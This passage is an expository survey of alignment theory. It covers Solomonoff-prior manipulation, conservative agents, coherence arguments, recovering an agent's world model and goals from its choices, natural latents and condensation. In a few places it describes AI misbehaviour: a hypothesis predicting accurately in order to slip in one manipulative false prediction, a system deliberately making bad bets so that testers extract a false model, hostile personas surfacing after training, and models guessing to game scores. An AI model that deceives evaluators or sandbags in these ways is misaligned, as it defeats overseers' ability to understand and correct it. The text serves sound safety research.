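A short program can specify simple laws of physics and run them for a very long time. Civilisations might evolve inside the simulation and work out that reasoners elsewhere base important decisions on Solomonoff's prior. They might also realise that one of the short programs in that prior simulates their universe and takes its predictions from one easily described place in it. They could then write accurate predictions there until the reasoner trusts the program, and write a false one when a decision matters to them.

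The true hypothesis would also be on the list, but it could have less weight. It must describe the laws of physics and also specify where in the universe the reasoner's data come from, which may take many bits. The simulated civilisations could save some of those bits by concentrating on the places where important decisions happen.

Solomonoff's theorem does not rule this out. Suppose the true program is 100 bits long and the manipulative one is 90. As long as both predict correctly, the manipulative program keeps 1,024 times the weight of the true one. Its single false prediction adds about ten bits of error, well within the theorem's limit of 100. The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs, and one error at the wrong moment may be enough for the manipulation to succeed.

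Several steps in the argument are open to doubt. The civilisations would have to predict the reasoner's data accurately, guess which programming language defines its prior, and care about influencing a universe they can never visit. Nobody has a convincing estimate of how many bits they would save. Simulating a universe until life evolves also takes an enormous amount of computation, so a prior that penalises slow programs would give these hypotheses far less weight. But it would also penalise the true hypothesis if simulating the real world takes a lot of computation. And no existing AI system works by listing programs in order of length. The argument is most useful as a warning that a hypothesis can predict perfectly for a long time because something inside it has a reason to predict well.

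Michael Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent that plans with a set of hypotheses rather than only the most probable one. The agent adds models of the world to the set, starting with the one it currently considers most probable, until their total probability passes a threshold, such as 99%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. At any step it may also let a mentor, such as a human, act in its place.

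Cohen and Hutter proved that if the threshold is high enough, the agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't need to list the events that worry them. The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and hands over control less and less often. Related methods penalise an agent for departing from a Bayesian imitation of its mentor.

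A manipulative model could not make a harmful action look good to this agent while the true model was also in the set, because the true model would lower the action's worst case. It could still influence the agent by falsely predicting bad outcomes for the alternatives. Cohen and Hutter also assume realizability, meaning that one of the models in the set is true. Each of their models is a complete description of the world, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be correct about part of the world and leave the rest open. If none of the models were true, they could all fail to predict the same danger.

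## What does behaviour reveal about an agent's goals and its model of the world?

The designers of an agent like AIXI choose its hypotheses and its reward, but nobody chooses them for a trained neural network. Its overseers therefore have to infer its goals and beliefs, often from its behaviour alone. Economists have worked on inferring goals from behaviour since the 1940s.

### From preferences to utility

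Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, or axioms, are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. **Completeness** means that for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both. **Transitivity** means that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. **Continuity** rules out abrupt reversals of preference. **Independence** means that mixing the same third lottery into both X and Y, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. An agent's preferences match the expected values of some utility function *u* if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. The preferences determine *u* except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales.

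The proof shows how to measure *u*. The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between some other outcome and a 70% chance of the best (with a 30% chance of the worst), that outcome has utility 0.7. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. Each lottery is therefore equivalent to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best.

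The usual argument for expecting a capable agent to obey the axioms is the **money pump**. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it has A, it will pay a cent to swap it for C, another cent to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. It then has what it started with and is three cents poorer. Levine suggests that competition may eliminate agents like this.

Many writers on AI safety have made the stronger claim that any agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited in some such way. They concluded that advanced AI systems would be utility maximisers, and therefore likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

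### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that nobody has proved the stronger claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern exploitation. The complete class theorem, which people also often cite, does rule out wasteful policies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after someone adds the dollar, it has a "preferential gap" between the two, which completeness forbids.

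There is a money pump for such agents too. Let A be the egg with the dollar, A⁻ the egg alone, and B the album. An agent that has A may swap it for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then swap B for A⁻, since it doesn't prefer B to A⁻, and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require it to make these swaps, and it can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has swapped A for B will refuse to swap B for A⁻.

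This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. The policy could only do so if the agent preferred A⁻ to B. In that case it would also prefer A to B, so both possible outcomes after the first swap would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

One critic replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent names a price, positive or negative, for switching from any state of the world to any other, and no cycle of switches costs it money overall. If it would pay to switch from state A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to switch from C back to A. Thornley answered that the theorem only excludes cycles, which is weaker than the transitivity that von Neumann and Morgenstern need. The critic acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has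 complete preferences. They eventually agreed on the mathematics, and agreed that any argument for danger from AI must separately show that AI systems will have goals.

Thornley's objection seems right about what people have proved, but it may be hard to tell the two kinds of agent apart by their behaviour. An agent that trades A for B and then refuses to trade B for A⁻ behaves just like one that values A and B equally. An observer may be able to distinguish them only by rerunning the choices with the offers in a different order.

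Fitting a utility function is also easy if the function can depend on the agent's whole history. Any deterministic policy, however foolish, maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which every action follows the policy and 0 to all others. A useful theorem therefore has to limit what the utility function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024), for example, considers a world without randomness and an agent whose values depend only on the world's state at some final time.

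### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, represents a goal as a probability distribution *g* over observations. The agent acts so that its observations are unsurprising according to *g*. In Levine's example, a creature whose *g* is concentrated around a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

This translates directly into utility. If the agent observes *x*ₜ at time *t*, set

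*u* = Σ log *g*(*x*ₜ).

Maximising the expected value of *u* is then the same as minimising expected surprise. Conversely, any bounded utility function on observations is log *g* plus a constant, for some *g*. A creature whose *g* assigns 90% probability to being warm and 10% to being cold wants to be warm all the time, rather than cold a tenth of the time, because always being warm minimises its expected surprise.

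Active inference also rewards the agent for the mutual information between the hidden state of the world and the agent's next observation, so the agent values learning for its own sake, whereas an ordinary utility maximiser values information only when it helps with something else.

### Finding a causal model in an agent's choices

Suppose the overseer knows the agent's goal and wants to find its model of the world. In a version of an example from Levine, the agent wants to cure a patient and chooses between two treatments. Treatment A can work only if a hidden variable is 1, and treatment B only if it is 0. The overseer sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent what α is, and sees which treatment it picks.

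Let *a* be the probability that A works when the variable is 1, and *b* the probability that B works when it is 0. The agent should be indifferent when

α*a* = (1 − α)*b*.

If the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4, then 0.4*a* = 0.6*b*, so it believes B is two thirds as effective as A.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) develops this trick into a theorem. It describes the environment as a **causal Bayesian network**, a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes how one variable gets its value without changing how the others get theirs. For example, making smoke with a machine doesn't change the probability of a fire, even though observing smoke normally raises it.

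An agent's choices can reveal whether it treats smoke as a cause of fire. Suppose the agent must say whether there is a fire, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With probability *q* the tester turns on a smoke machine, and otherwise she lights a fire. The agent knows *q* but sees neither smoke nor fire. If *p* is the chance of a fire when the machine is on, the overall chance of a fire is *qp* + (1 − *q*). The agent should change its answer when this equals ½, which means that

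*p* = 1 − 1/(2*q*).

If the agent changes its answer at *q* = 5/9, then *p* is 0.1. The tester then repeats the experiment, replacing the machine with a fan that clears away all smoke. If the agent again changes its answer at 5/9, it treats a fire as equally likely with and without smoke, so it does not treat smoke as a cause of fire.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent acts optimally under every mixture of such interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility, either directly or through what it observes. If its regret under each intervention is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate model. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and the model may leave out weak causal links.

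A thermostat doesn't meet the condition. If someone connects a thermostat designed for a heater to an air conditioner, it makes a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would need to track what each mechanism does.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about both the agent and the tester. The tester must know the agent's utility function and tell the agent which intervention is in force. The interventions must cover every variable in the environment and include hiding some of the agent's observations. The theorem also fails in some finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the results but not their average.

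The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not change the variables that its utility depends on. This holds for classifying an image but not for driving a car. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this condition. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the theorem to decisions that affect the environment.

They also prove, conversely, that anyone with a good approximate causal model can work out low-regret policies for any utility function on the same variables. In principle, someone could therefore use the policy of an agent that is robust enough at one harmless task to work out how to do a harmful one.

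### Finding a predictive model in long goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals and keep the environment fixed. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe each one and reach it from any other. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

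Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The tester gives the agent the goal of pulling the lever 100 times and having the door open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The agent's first move must show which of the two it is attempting. Since the agent can't influence how often the door opens, its choice is a bet. A perfect agent bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is 29 or lower and on "at most *r*" when *r* is 30 or higher. The tester finds this switching point, 30, and divides it by 100 to get the door's probability of opening, 0.3.

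An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because a bad enough bet would break the condition on its success rate. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the tester's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the lever example, the first move, each pull and each result count as sub-goals, so *n* is 201. If δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9), the estimate is still within 0.15, or within 0.015 with 10,000 pulls. So an agent can fail at most long tasks and still have a policy that determines an accurate model.

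The bound is less useful for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound is about 0.003 when *n* is 201 and δ is 0.1, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition.

Nothing similar holds for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this type may reveal nothing about the exact probabilities.

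They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The average error of the recovered models still fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything.

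Pursuing many goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with many interventions. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing whether one causes the other. The agent needs to know this only if someone might interfere with one of them.

Neither theorem shows that there is a model inside the agent. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the conditions, and a tester could extract a model from it, but the table does no modelling. Richens and colleagues likewise say that the policy encodes the model, but that the agent doesn't necessarily use it to plan. However, the tester needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so the method could be tried on a system whose parameters are private.

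Extracting an agent's model is also difficult in practice. To confirm that the agent's regret is low, a tester has to know how well the best policy would do, which usually requires the model she is trying to extract. A system that recognised the test could make some bad bets on purpose and give her a false model. The 2024 theorem also assumes that she can get unlimited, exact answers about the agent's policy. One of Levine's open problems is how many experiments she would need if she saw only one sampled action each time. Even if she extracted the agent's own model, people might not be able to understand its variables.

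### Telling goals from mistakes

Both theorems depend on knowing the agent's goal. If the goal is unknown, the doctor's switch at α = 0.4 has other explanations. The doctor might believe that the treatments are equally effective but consider a cure by B only two thirds as good as a cure by A, perhaps because of B's side effects. Or the doctor might have ordinary beliefs and values but be biased towards A.

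In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour. They usually assume that people act optimally, or at least choose better options more often than worse ones. But people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming anything about a person's rationality.

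Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a **planner** *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees the policy π = *p*(R) and tries to work out *p* and R. Any R fits this policy when paired with the planner that produces π regardless of the reward. More observation doesn't help, because they assume that the observer already knows π completely.

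The agent from the coin game that always moves right may want to move right and be good at it. It may instead want the coin but have a faulty way of finding it. It may even want to avoid the coin but plan so badly that it keeps collecting coins during training. All three explanations predict the same moves in every level.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can favour the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Since a planner and a reward together produce the policy, no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But at least three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy:

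- a planner that always produces π, with a reward that is always zero;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- the same pair with the signs reversed, so that the person always does what they like least.

A program that already contains π needs only a few more lines to specify any of these, so they are among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. Reversing the signs of the true pair also gives an explanation that is almost as short as the original. If (*p*, R) explains someone's behaviour, so does −R with a planner that minimises wherever *p* would maximise, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a person loves something or hates it.

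Choosing the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour can lead an AI system to serve that person very badly. If every reward function remains possible, then any policy the system might follow on the person's behalf has, under some reward function, at least half the worst possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. They reason that it must include a lot of detail about human bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include by how much. The results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. They hold for languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

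People often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they could not have learned from observation alone, and that an AI system would need some of these too. One such assumption might be that when people say they made a mistake, this is evidence that they did. But people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

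### When an agent is made of smaller agents

An agent with a preferential gap can resemble a committee whose members disagree, much as a person may want both to work and to sleep. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when such a committee benefits all its members.

As in active inference, each member is a probability distribution P*ᵢ* over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome *o* is log P*ᵢ*(*o*). A natural way to combine the members is to add up their utilities with weights β*ᵢ* that sum to 1, then turn the total back into a distribution. The result is the **logarithmic pool**:

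P(*o*) = (1/Z) × Π P*ᵢ*(*o*)^β*ᵢ*,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher when outcomes come from P than when they come from its own distribution. In other words, P gives it less surprise on average, by its own standards.

With only two possible outcomes, two members who disagree can't both gain. Suppose they are choosing between pizza and curry. The pool's probability of pizza lies between the probabilities the members give it. If both favour pizza, the keener one loses. If they have different favourites, each gets its favourite less often than it would alone.

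With three outcomes, both can gain. Suppose two members with equal weights both like pizza best, but the first has curry as its second choice and the second has sushi:

| Source of the outcome | Pizza | Curry | Sushi | First member's average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 83% | 16% | 1% | 0.71 bits |
| Second member alone | 83% | 1% | 16% | 1.31 bits |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.2% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.65 bits |
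| Simple average | 83% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 1.01 bits |

The logarithmic pool makes their shared favourite more likely because each member nearly rules out the other's second choice. Each member's average surprise falls from 0.71 bits to 0.65. A simple average amounts to picking one member at random and letting it decide. Lee and colleagues prove that with simple or weighted averages, no member can gain without another losing.

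Even with logarithmic pooling, some groups are incompatible, meaning that at least one member loses under every choice of positive weights. And when a member benefits, the smaller agents that make it up may not. For example, a person may benefit from joining a team while the part of them that wants to sleep is worse off.

Lee and colleagues apply this to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. After a chatbot has been trained to be friendly, users sometimes find it easier to bring out a hostile persona. In the model, if training gives a friendly component more weight but must leave the overall distribution almost unchanged, another change has to cancel the extra friendliness. If no other friendly component loses weight, a hostile one must gain some. They also prove that, for small changes, deliberately bringing out the hostile component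 and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing the friendly one alone.

These theorems don't readily extend to real chatbots. The model equates what an agent expects with what it wants, but a forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance may be hoping for sun. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found such sub-agents in any trained network. They prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different members from two up. A network's output probabilities alone therefore can't reveal which sub-agents it contains, or whether it contains any.

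## When can one mind's concepts be translated into another's?

Even if a tester recovers an AI system's model of the world from its choices, she may not understand the model's variables. This matters because people use their own concepts to give instructions and check the results. Suppose an engineer tells an AI system to keep the gas in a tank below 80°C. The system predicts the tank's sensor readings as well as she does, but it may have no internal quantity that corresponds to temperature. If so, it is unclear what her instruction refers to inside the system, and she can't look inside to find out whether it predicts that the tank will overheat.

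The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and still have very different internal structures. This worry is practical with current training methods. According to Levine, even the engineers who design an AI system often can't follow its thinking except by reading the text it writes while reasoning.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten people work full time on natural abstractions, the search for conditions under which a translation must exist. They hope to use the concepts inside an AI system to inspect it. A more ambitious aim is to find the component that represents the system's goal and replace it with its users' values, expressed in concepts the system already has.

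### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a model that explains how observed quantities depend on each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, divide the observations into parts and call a latent variable Λ **natural** if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, the parts are independent, so learning one part gives no information about the others.
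- **Redundancy:** any one part is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. If two well-separated regions of the gas each contain a vast number of molecules, measuring either region gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

The colour of a bicycle's frame in a photograph meets the second condition, because any small patch of the frame shows it. It may not meet the first, since the patches also share the same lighting.

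Often there is no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that two parts have an exact natural latent only if they are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either part alone. Two bits that agree 90% of the time don't meet this condition. They are independent given the first bit, but someone who sees only the second still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first. A constant can be computed from either bit, but it explains none of the 0.53 bits of information they share.

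### Why a translation must exist

Let Λ be the engineer's latent variable and M the AI system's latent variable, or all of its latent variables taken together. Both assign the same probabilities to the observations X₁ and X₂. The theorem is that if Λ satisfies redundancy and M satisfies mediation, then M determines Λ.

The proof uses two quantities. The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. The conditional mutual information I(A; B | C) is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. Let

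ε_M = I(X₁; X₂ | M)

be the dependence that M leaves between the parts. Redundancy means that Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. According to the **data-processing inequality**, a calculation on one variable cannot create information about another. Therefore

H(Λ | M) = I(Λ; Λ | M) = I(*f*₁(X₁); *f*₂(X₂) | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) = ε_M.

The first step holds because learning a variable removes all uncertainty about it. If M separates the parts perfectly, then ε_M is zero and M leaves no uncertainty about Λ.

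Real observations usually leave some doubt about Λ. Suppose H(Λ | X₁) is at most ε₁ bits and H(Λ | X₂) is at most ε₂ bits.

1. H(Λ | M) = I(Λ; X₁ | M) + H(Λ | M, X₁) ≤ I(Λ; X₁ | M) + ε₁, because also knowing M can't increase the uncertainty that X₁ leaves.
2. I(Λ; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(Λ; X₁ | M, X₂) ≤ ε_M + ε₂, because X₁ cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ than X₂ has left.
3. H(Λ | M) ≤ ε_M + ε₁ + ε₂, from 1 and 2.

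So small failures of the conditions cause only small failures of translation.

The engineer needs to know only that M separates the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if her own latent satisfies mediation, nothing weaker than redundancy would give her this guarantee. The AI system might use X₁ itself as its latent variable, which separates the parts trivially, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it. For the guarantee to cover this case, X₁ alone must determine Λ. By the same argument, X₂ alone must also determine Λ.

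If both reasoners have natural latents for the same parts, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same variable under different labels. A natural latent is also the smallest variable that separates the parts and the largest that can be recovered from each of them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many kinds of mind will therefore use such variables. A system that can pass along only limited information has a reason to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and one that must cope with missing inputs has a reason to track what any single input can supply. They give a plausible argument for this, but not a proof.

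### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin's probability of heads (its bias) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone tosses the coin 1,000 times. The first 500 tosses are one part and the last 500 are the other. The bias separates the two parts exactly, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one part from the other. But 500 tosses reveal the bias only to within about 0.02, so neither part determines it. No finite number of tosses could, since the bias has infinitely many digits.

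A coarser variable is easier to recover but explains less. The two halves share about 3.4 bits of information, and the options compare roughly as follows:

| Latent variable | Dependence left between the halves | Uncertainty left after seeing one half |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | none | unlimited |
| Which of ten equal bands contains the bias | 0.6 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Which side the coin favours | 2.5 bits | 0.06 bits |

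With ten bands, the theorem guarantees that any latent variable that separates the halves exactly leaves at most about 0.9 of the 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the band, which is a rather loose guarantee. More tosses help, but slowly. Each doubling of the number of tosses adds about half a bit to the information the halves share, while the errors stay about the same size if the bands narrow at a suitable rate. Treating every toss as a separate part would be much worse, because a single toss reveals very little about the bias.

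Wentworth and Lorell work out a case in which the theorem's bound is tighter. They use two batches of 1,000 tosses and ask which side came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines the answer, while knowing only the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The actual figure is about 0.04.

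### Concepts that no observation settles

People also use concepts whose value they never learn exactly. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's work gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Once she has noticed either one, the other gives her almost no further information about the temperature, but she still doesn't know it exactly.

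Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a "stochastic" natural latent. Each part must give nearly as much information about it as all the parts together, but needn't determine it. The exact bias of the coin meets this standard fairly well, because the second half of the tosses adds only about half a bit to what the first half reveals about it. Stochastic latents give a weaker guarantee of translation, but they are easier to find in data, since a researcher can look for three variables each of which separates the other two.

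A proof that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also one that each part nearly determines would therefore be useful. In the bathroom example, the second latent might be whether the air is in the range that fogs the mirror. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof, and in August 2025 published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) describe working through that proof for about 20 hours, hoping to improve the bound, before they found that one step could in some cases increase the error without limit, which invalidated the proof.

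Harwood and Gillen then searched for counterexamples by computer. In small cases, where each part had two or three possible values, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. The coin example fits this pattern. Its errors total about 1 bit for the exact bias, judged by the weaker standard, and about 1.5 bits for the ten bands. A new proof appeared in August 2026, a year after the first.

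### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts share, but most concepts concern only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from notebooks tagged with the questions they bear on. For each visitor, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Storage and the clerk's thinking don't count.

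Condensation minimises how much the clerk has to fetch to answer each question, so it helps to put material that several answers share in its own notebook. For example, a notebook on differential equations could have the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Ordinary compression would instead put everything in one short, unreadable notebook, which the clerk would have to fetch for even the smallest question.

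In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy measures the amount of text. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three more tosses pick three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The table gives the number of bits a clerk must read to answer questions about different words.

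| How the information is filed | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The first arrangement makes the clerk read the topic again with every word. The third needs a second copy of the topic for word 1. In any arrangement, the clerk must read at least as much information as the entropy of the answers, and the second arrangement achieves this minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat calls this **perfect condensation**.

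His main theorem is that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree. For any set of questions, all the latent variables that bear on every question in the set jointly contain the same information in both condensations. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, they agree only approximately, and some information may move between neighbouring concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires only one of the two reasoners to have a natural latent. Eisenstat's theorem requires both systems to be well organised, but it matches a whole hierarchy of concepts instead of a single variable. When each system has just one latent variable that bears on more than one question, Eisenstat's result reduces to the agreement between natural latents.

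Perfect condensation is at least as demanding as redundancy. It requires any single answer to determine every latent variable that bears on it, as "cat" determines the topic. Suppose instead that two bits are fair coin tosses and a third is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of these bits determine the third, so all three contain only 2 bits of information. But no single bit gives any information about another, so they have nothing in common to put in a shared notebook, and the clerk has to read 3 bits.

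In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat weakens the requirement to "almost perfect condensation", under which a large enough group of the relevant observations must determine a latent variable, but a single observation needn't. In his example, each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice from a large set of biased ones, and it takes many sums together to determine the bias of a die. Eisenstat would like examples that are "a bit less artificial".

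Ordinary pictures are harder for the theory to handle. A model of a scene might have one latent variable for a tree's position and smaller ones for its branches. The tree's overall shape may be impossible to work out without observing any of the branches, so the theory has trouble separating the two levels.

Another difficult case is a path that goes up or down at random at each step. One reasoner might summarise the path by its height at the halfway point, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another uses different points. Both summaries are good, but their variables don't match one to one. Eisenstat expects that a few heights from one summary will roughly determine a height in the other, and wants a theorem that covers this looser kind of agreement.

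Demski has doubts about the information desk setup. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the most efficient arrangement would be a separate notebook for each answer, with no shared concepts. The theory's results therefore depend on an assumption about how people or machines use information, which Demski finds hard to justify except by pointing to those results.

### From a theorem to a usable translation

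Both theories assume that the two reasoners assign the same probabilities to the same observations, divided up in the same way. They may disagree about everything else, so this assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, suggests that they could agree on the readings of scientific instruments. But the systems that most worry alignment researchers would predict better than people do. If an AI system notices that a valve is about to fail and the engineer does not, the two will assign different probabilities to the tank's readings, and the theorem no longer applies as stated.

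A translation may also exist without anyone being able to compute it, because entropy does not depend on how hard a function is to compute. A system that stored the temperature in encrypted form, always with the same key, would satisfy the theorem because a function from its internal state to the temperature exists, but the engineer would still have to find that function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents.

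Perhaps the most serious limitation is that many of the concepts people need for oversight may not be natural latents. Whether a statement is a lie depends on both what the speaker said and what the speaker believed, and can't be determined from either alone. Consent and fairness also depend on several facts in combination. Temperature is an unusually favourable example because it can be measured from the molecules in any region of the gas.

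### Evidence from people and networks

Wentworth and Lorell argue that shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things a word might mean. Researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts in neural networks, and have successfully combined parts of separately trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different networks converge on a common way of representing the world.

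A theoretical result by Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang gives the hypothesis some support. They study a simple class of deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. They show that two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data by stochastic gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks), learn the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. Most of the best-fitting solutions lack this property, so the agreement comes from the training method. Their proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can fail.

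For alignment, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Most large models learn from text and pictures that people made, so they may share human concepts because they copied them. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments might share fewer. Also, two networks whose representations differ only by a rotation place the same inputs close together, but a single variable in one need not match any single variable in the other.

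Kirchner's experiments are a first attempt to use condensation on trained networks. Kirchner records a network's internal activity at the last word of each of 50,000 short passages, then compares three ways of dividing this activity into features. One is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes the activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The third picks directions at random, as a control. Each method's score is the number of bits its features save compared with filing each word separately.

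On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It scored best when each feature was active 15% of the time, the true rate. On the first eight words of children's stories, the autoencoder did better than PCA, which did better than random directions, in both a small network and GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The autoencoder's best feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

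PCA clearly did best on a third task. The network saw five random words, then the first one again, and had to supply the word that had followed it. Kirchner allowed each method only four yes-or-no features to represent the first word, which came from a pool of 50. The autoencoder's features each picked out a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and applied to about 2% of cases. PCA's features divided the pool more coarsely but gave some information about every word in it. On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner suggests that this is because concepts in ordinary text don't stay at fixed word positions, and that phrases or clauses might be better units.

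These results show that the score can rank methods sensibly on small problems, but they don't test Eisenstat's theorem, because Kirchner never checked whether two good descriptions of the same data contain the same concepts. An obvious experiment would be to train two autoencoders from different random starting points and compare their best features. The match may well be poor, since autoencoders trained on the same network from different starting points can find very different features.

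## How hard can an imperfect objective be optimised before it fails?

An engineer who cannot find her concept of temperature inside an AI system can still tell the system to keep a sensor's reading below 80. The reading is a **proxy**, a measurable objective that developers optimise in place of what they want. Proxies often fail in ordinary ways. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* explains that most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, so a model scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. Here the reward itself is wrong, whereas the agent in the coin game learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

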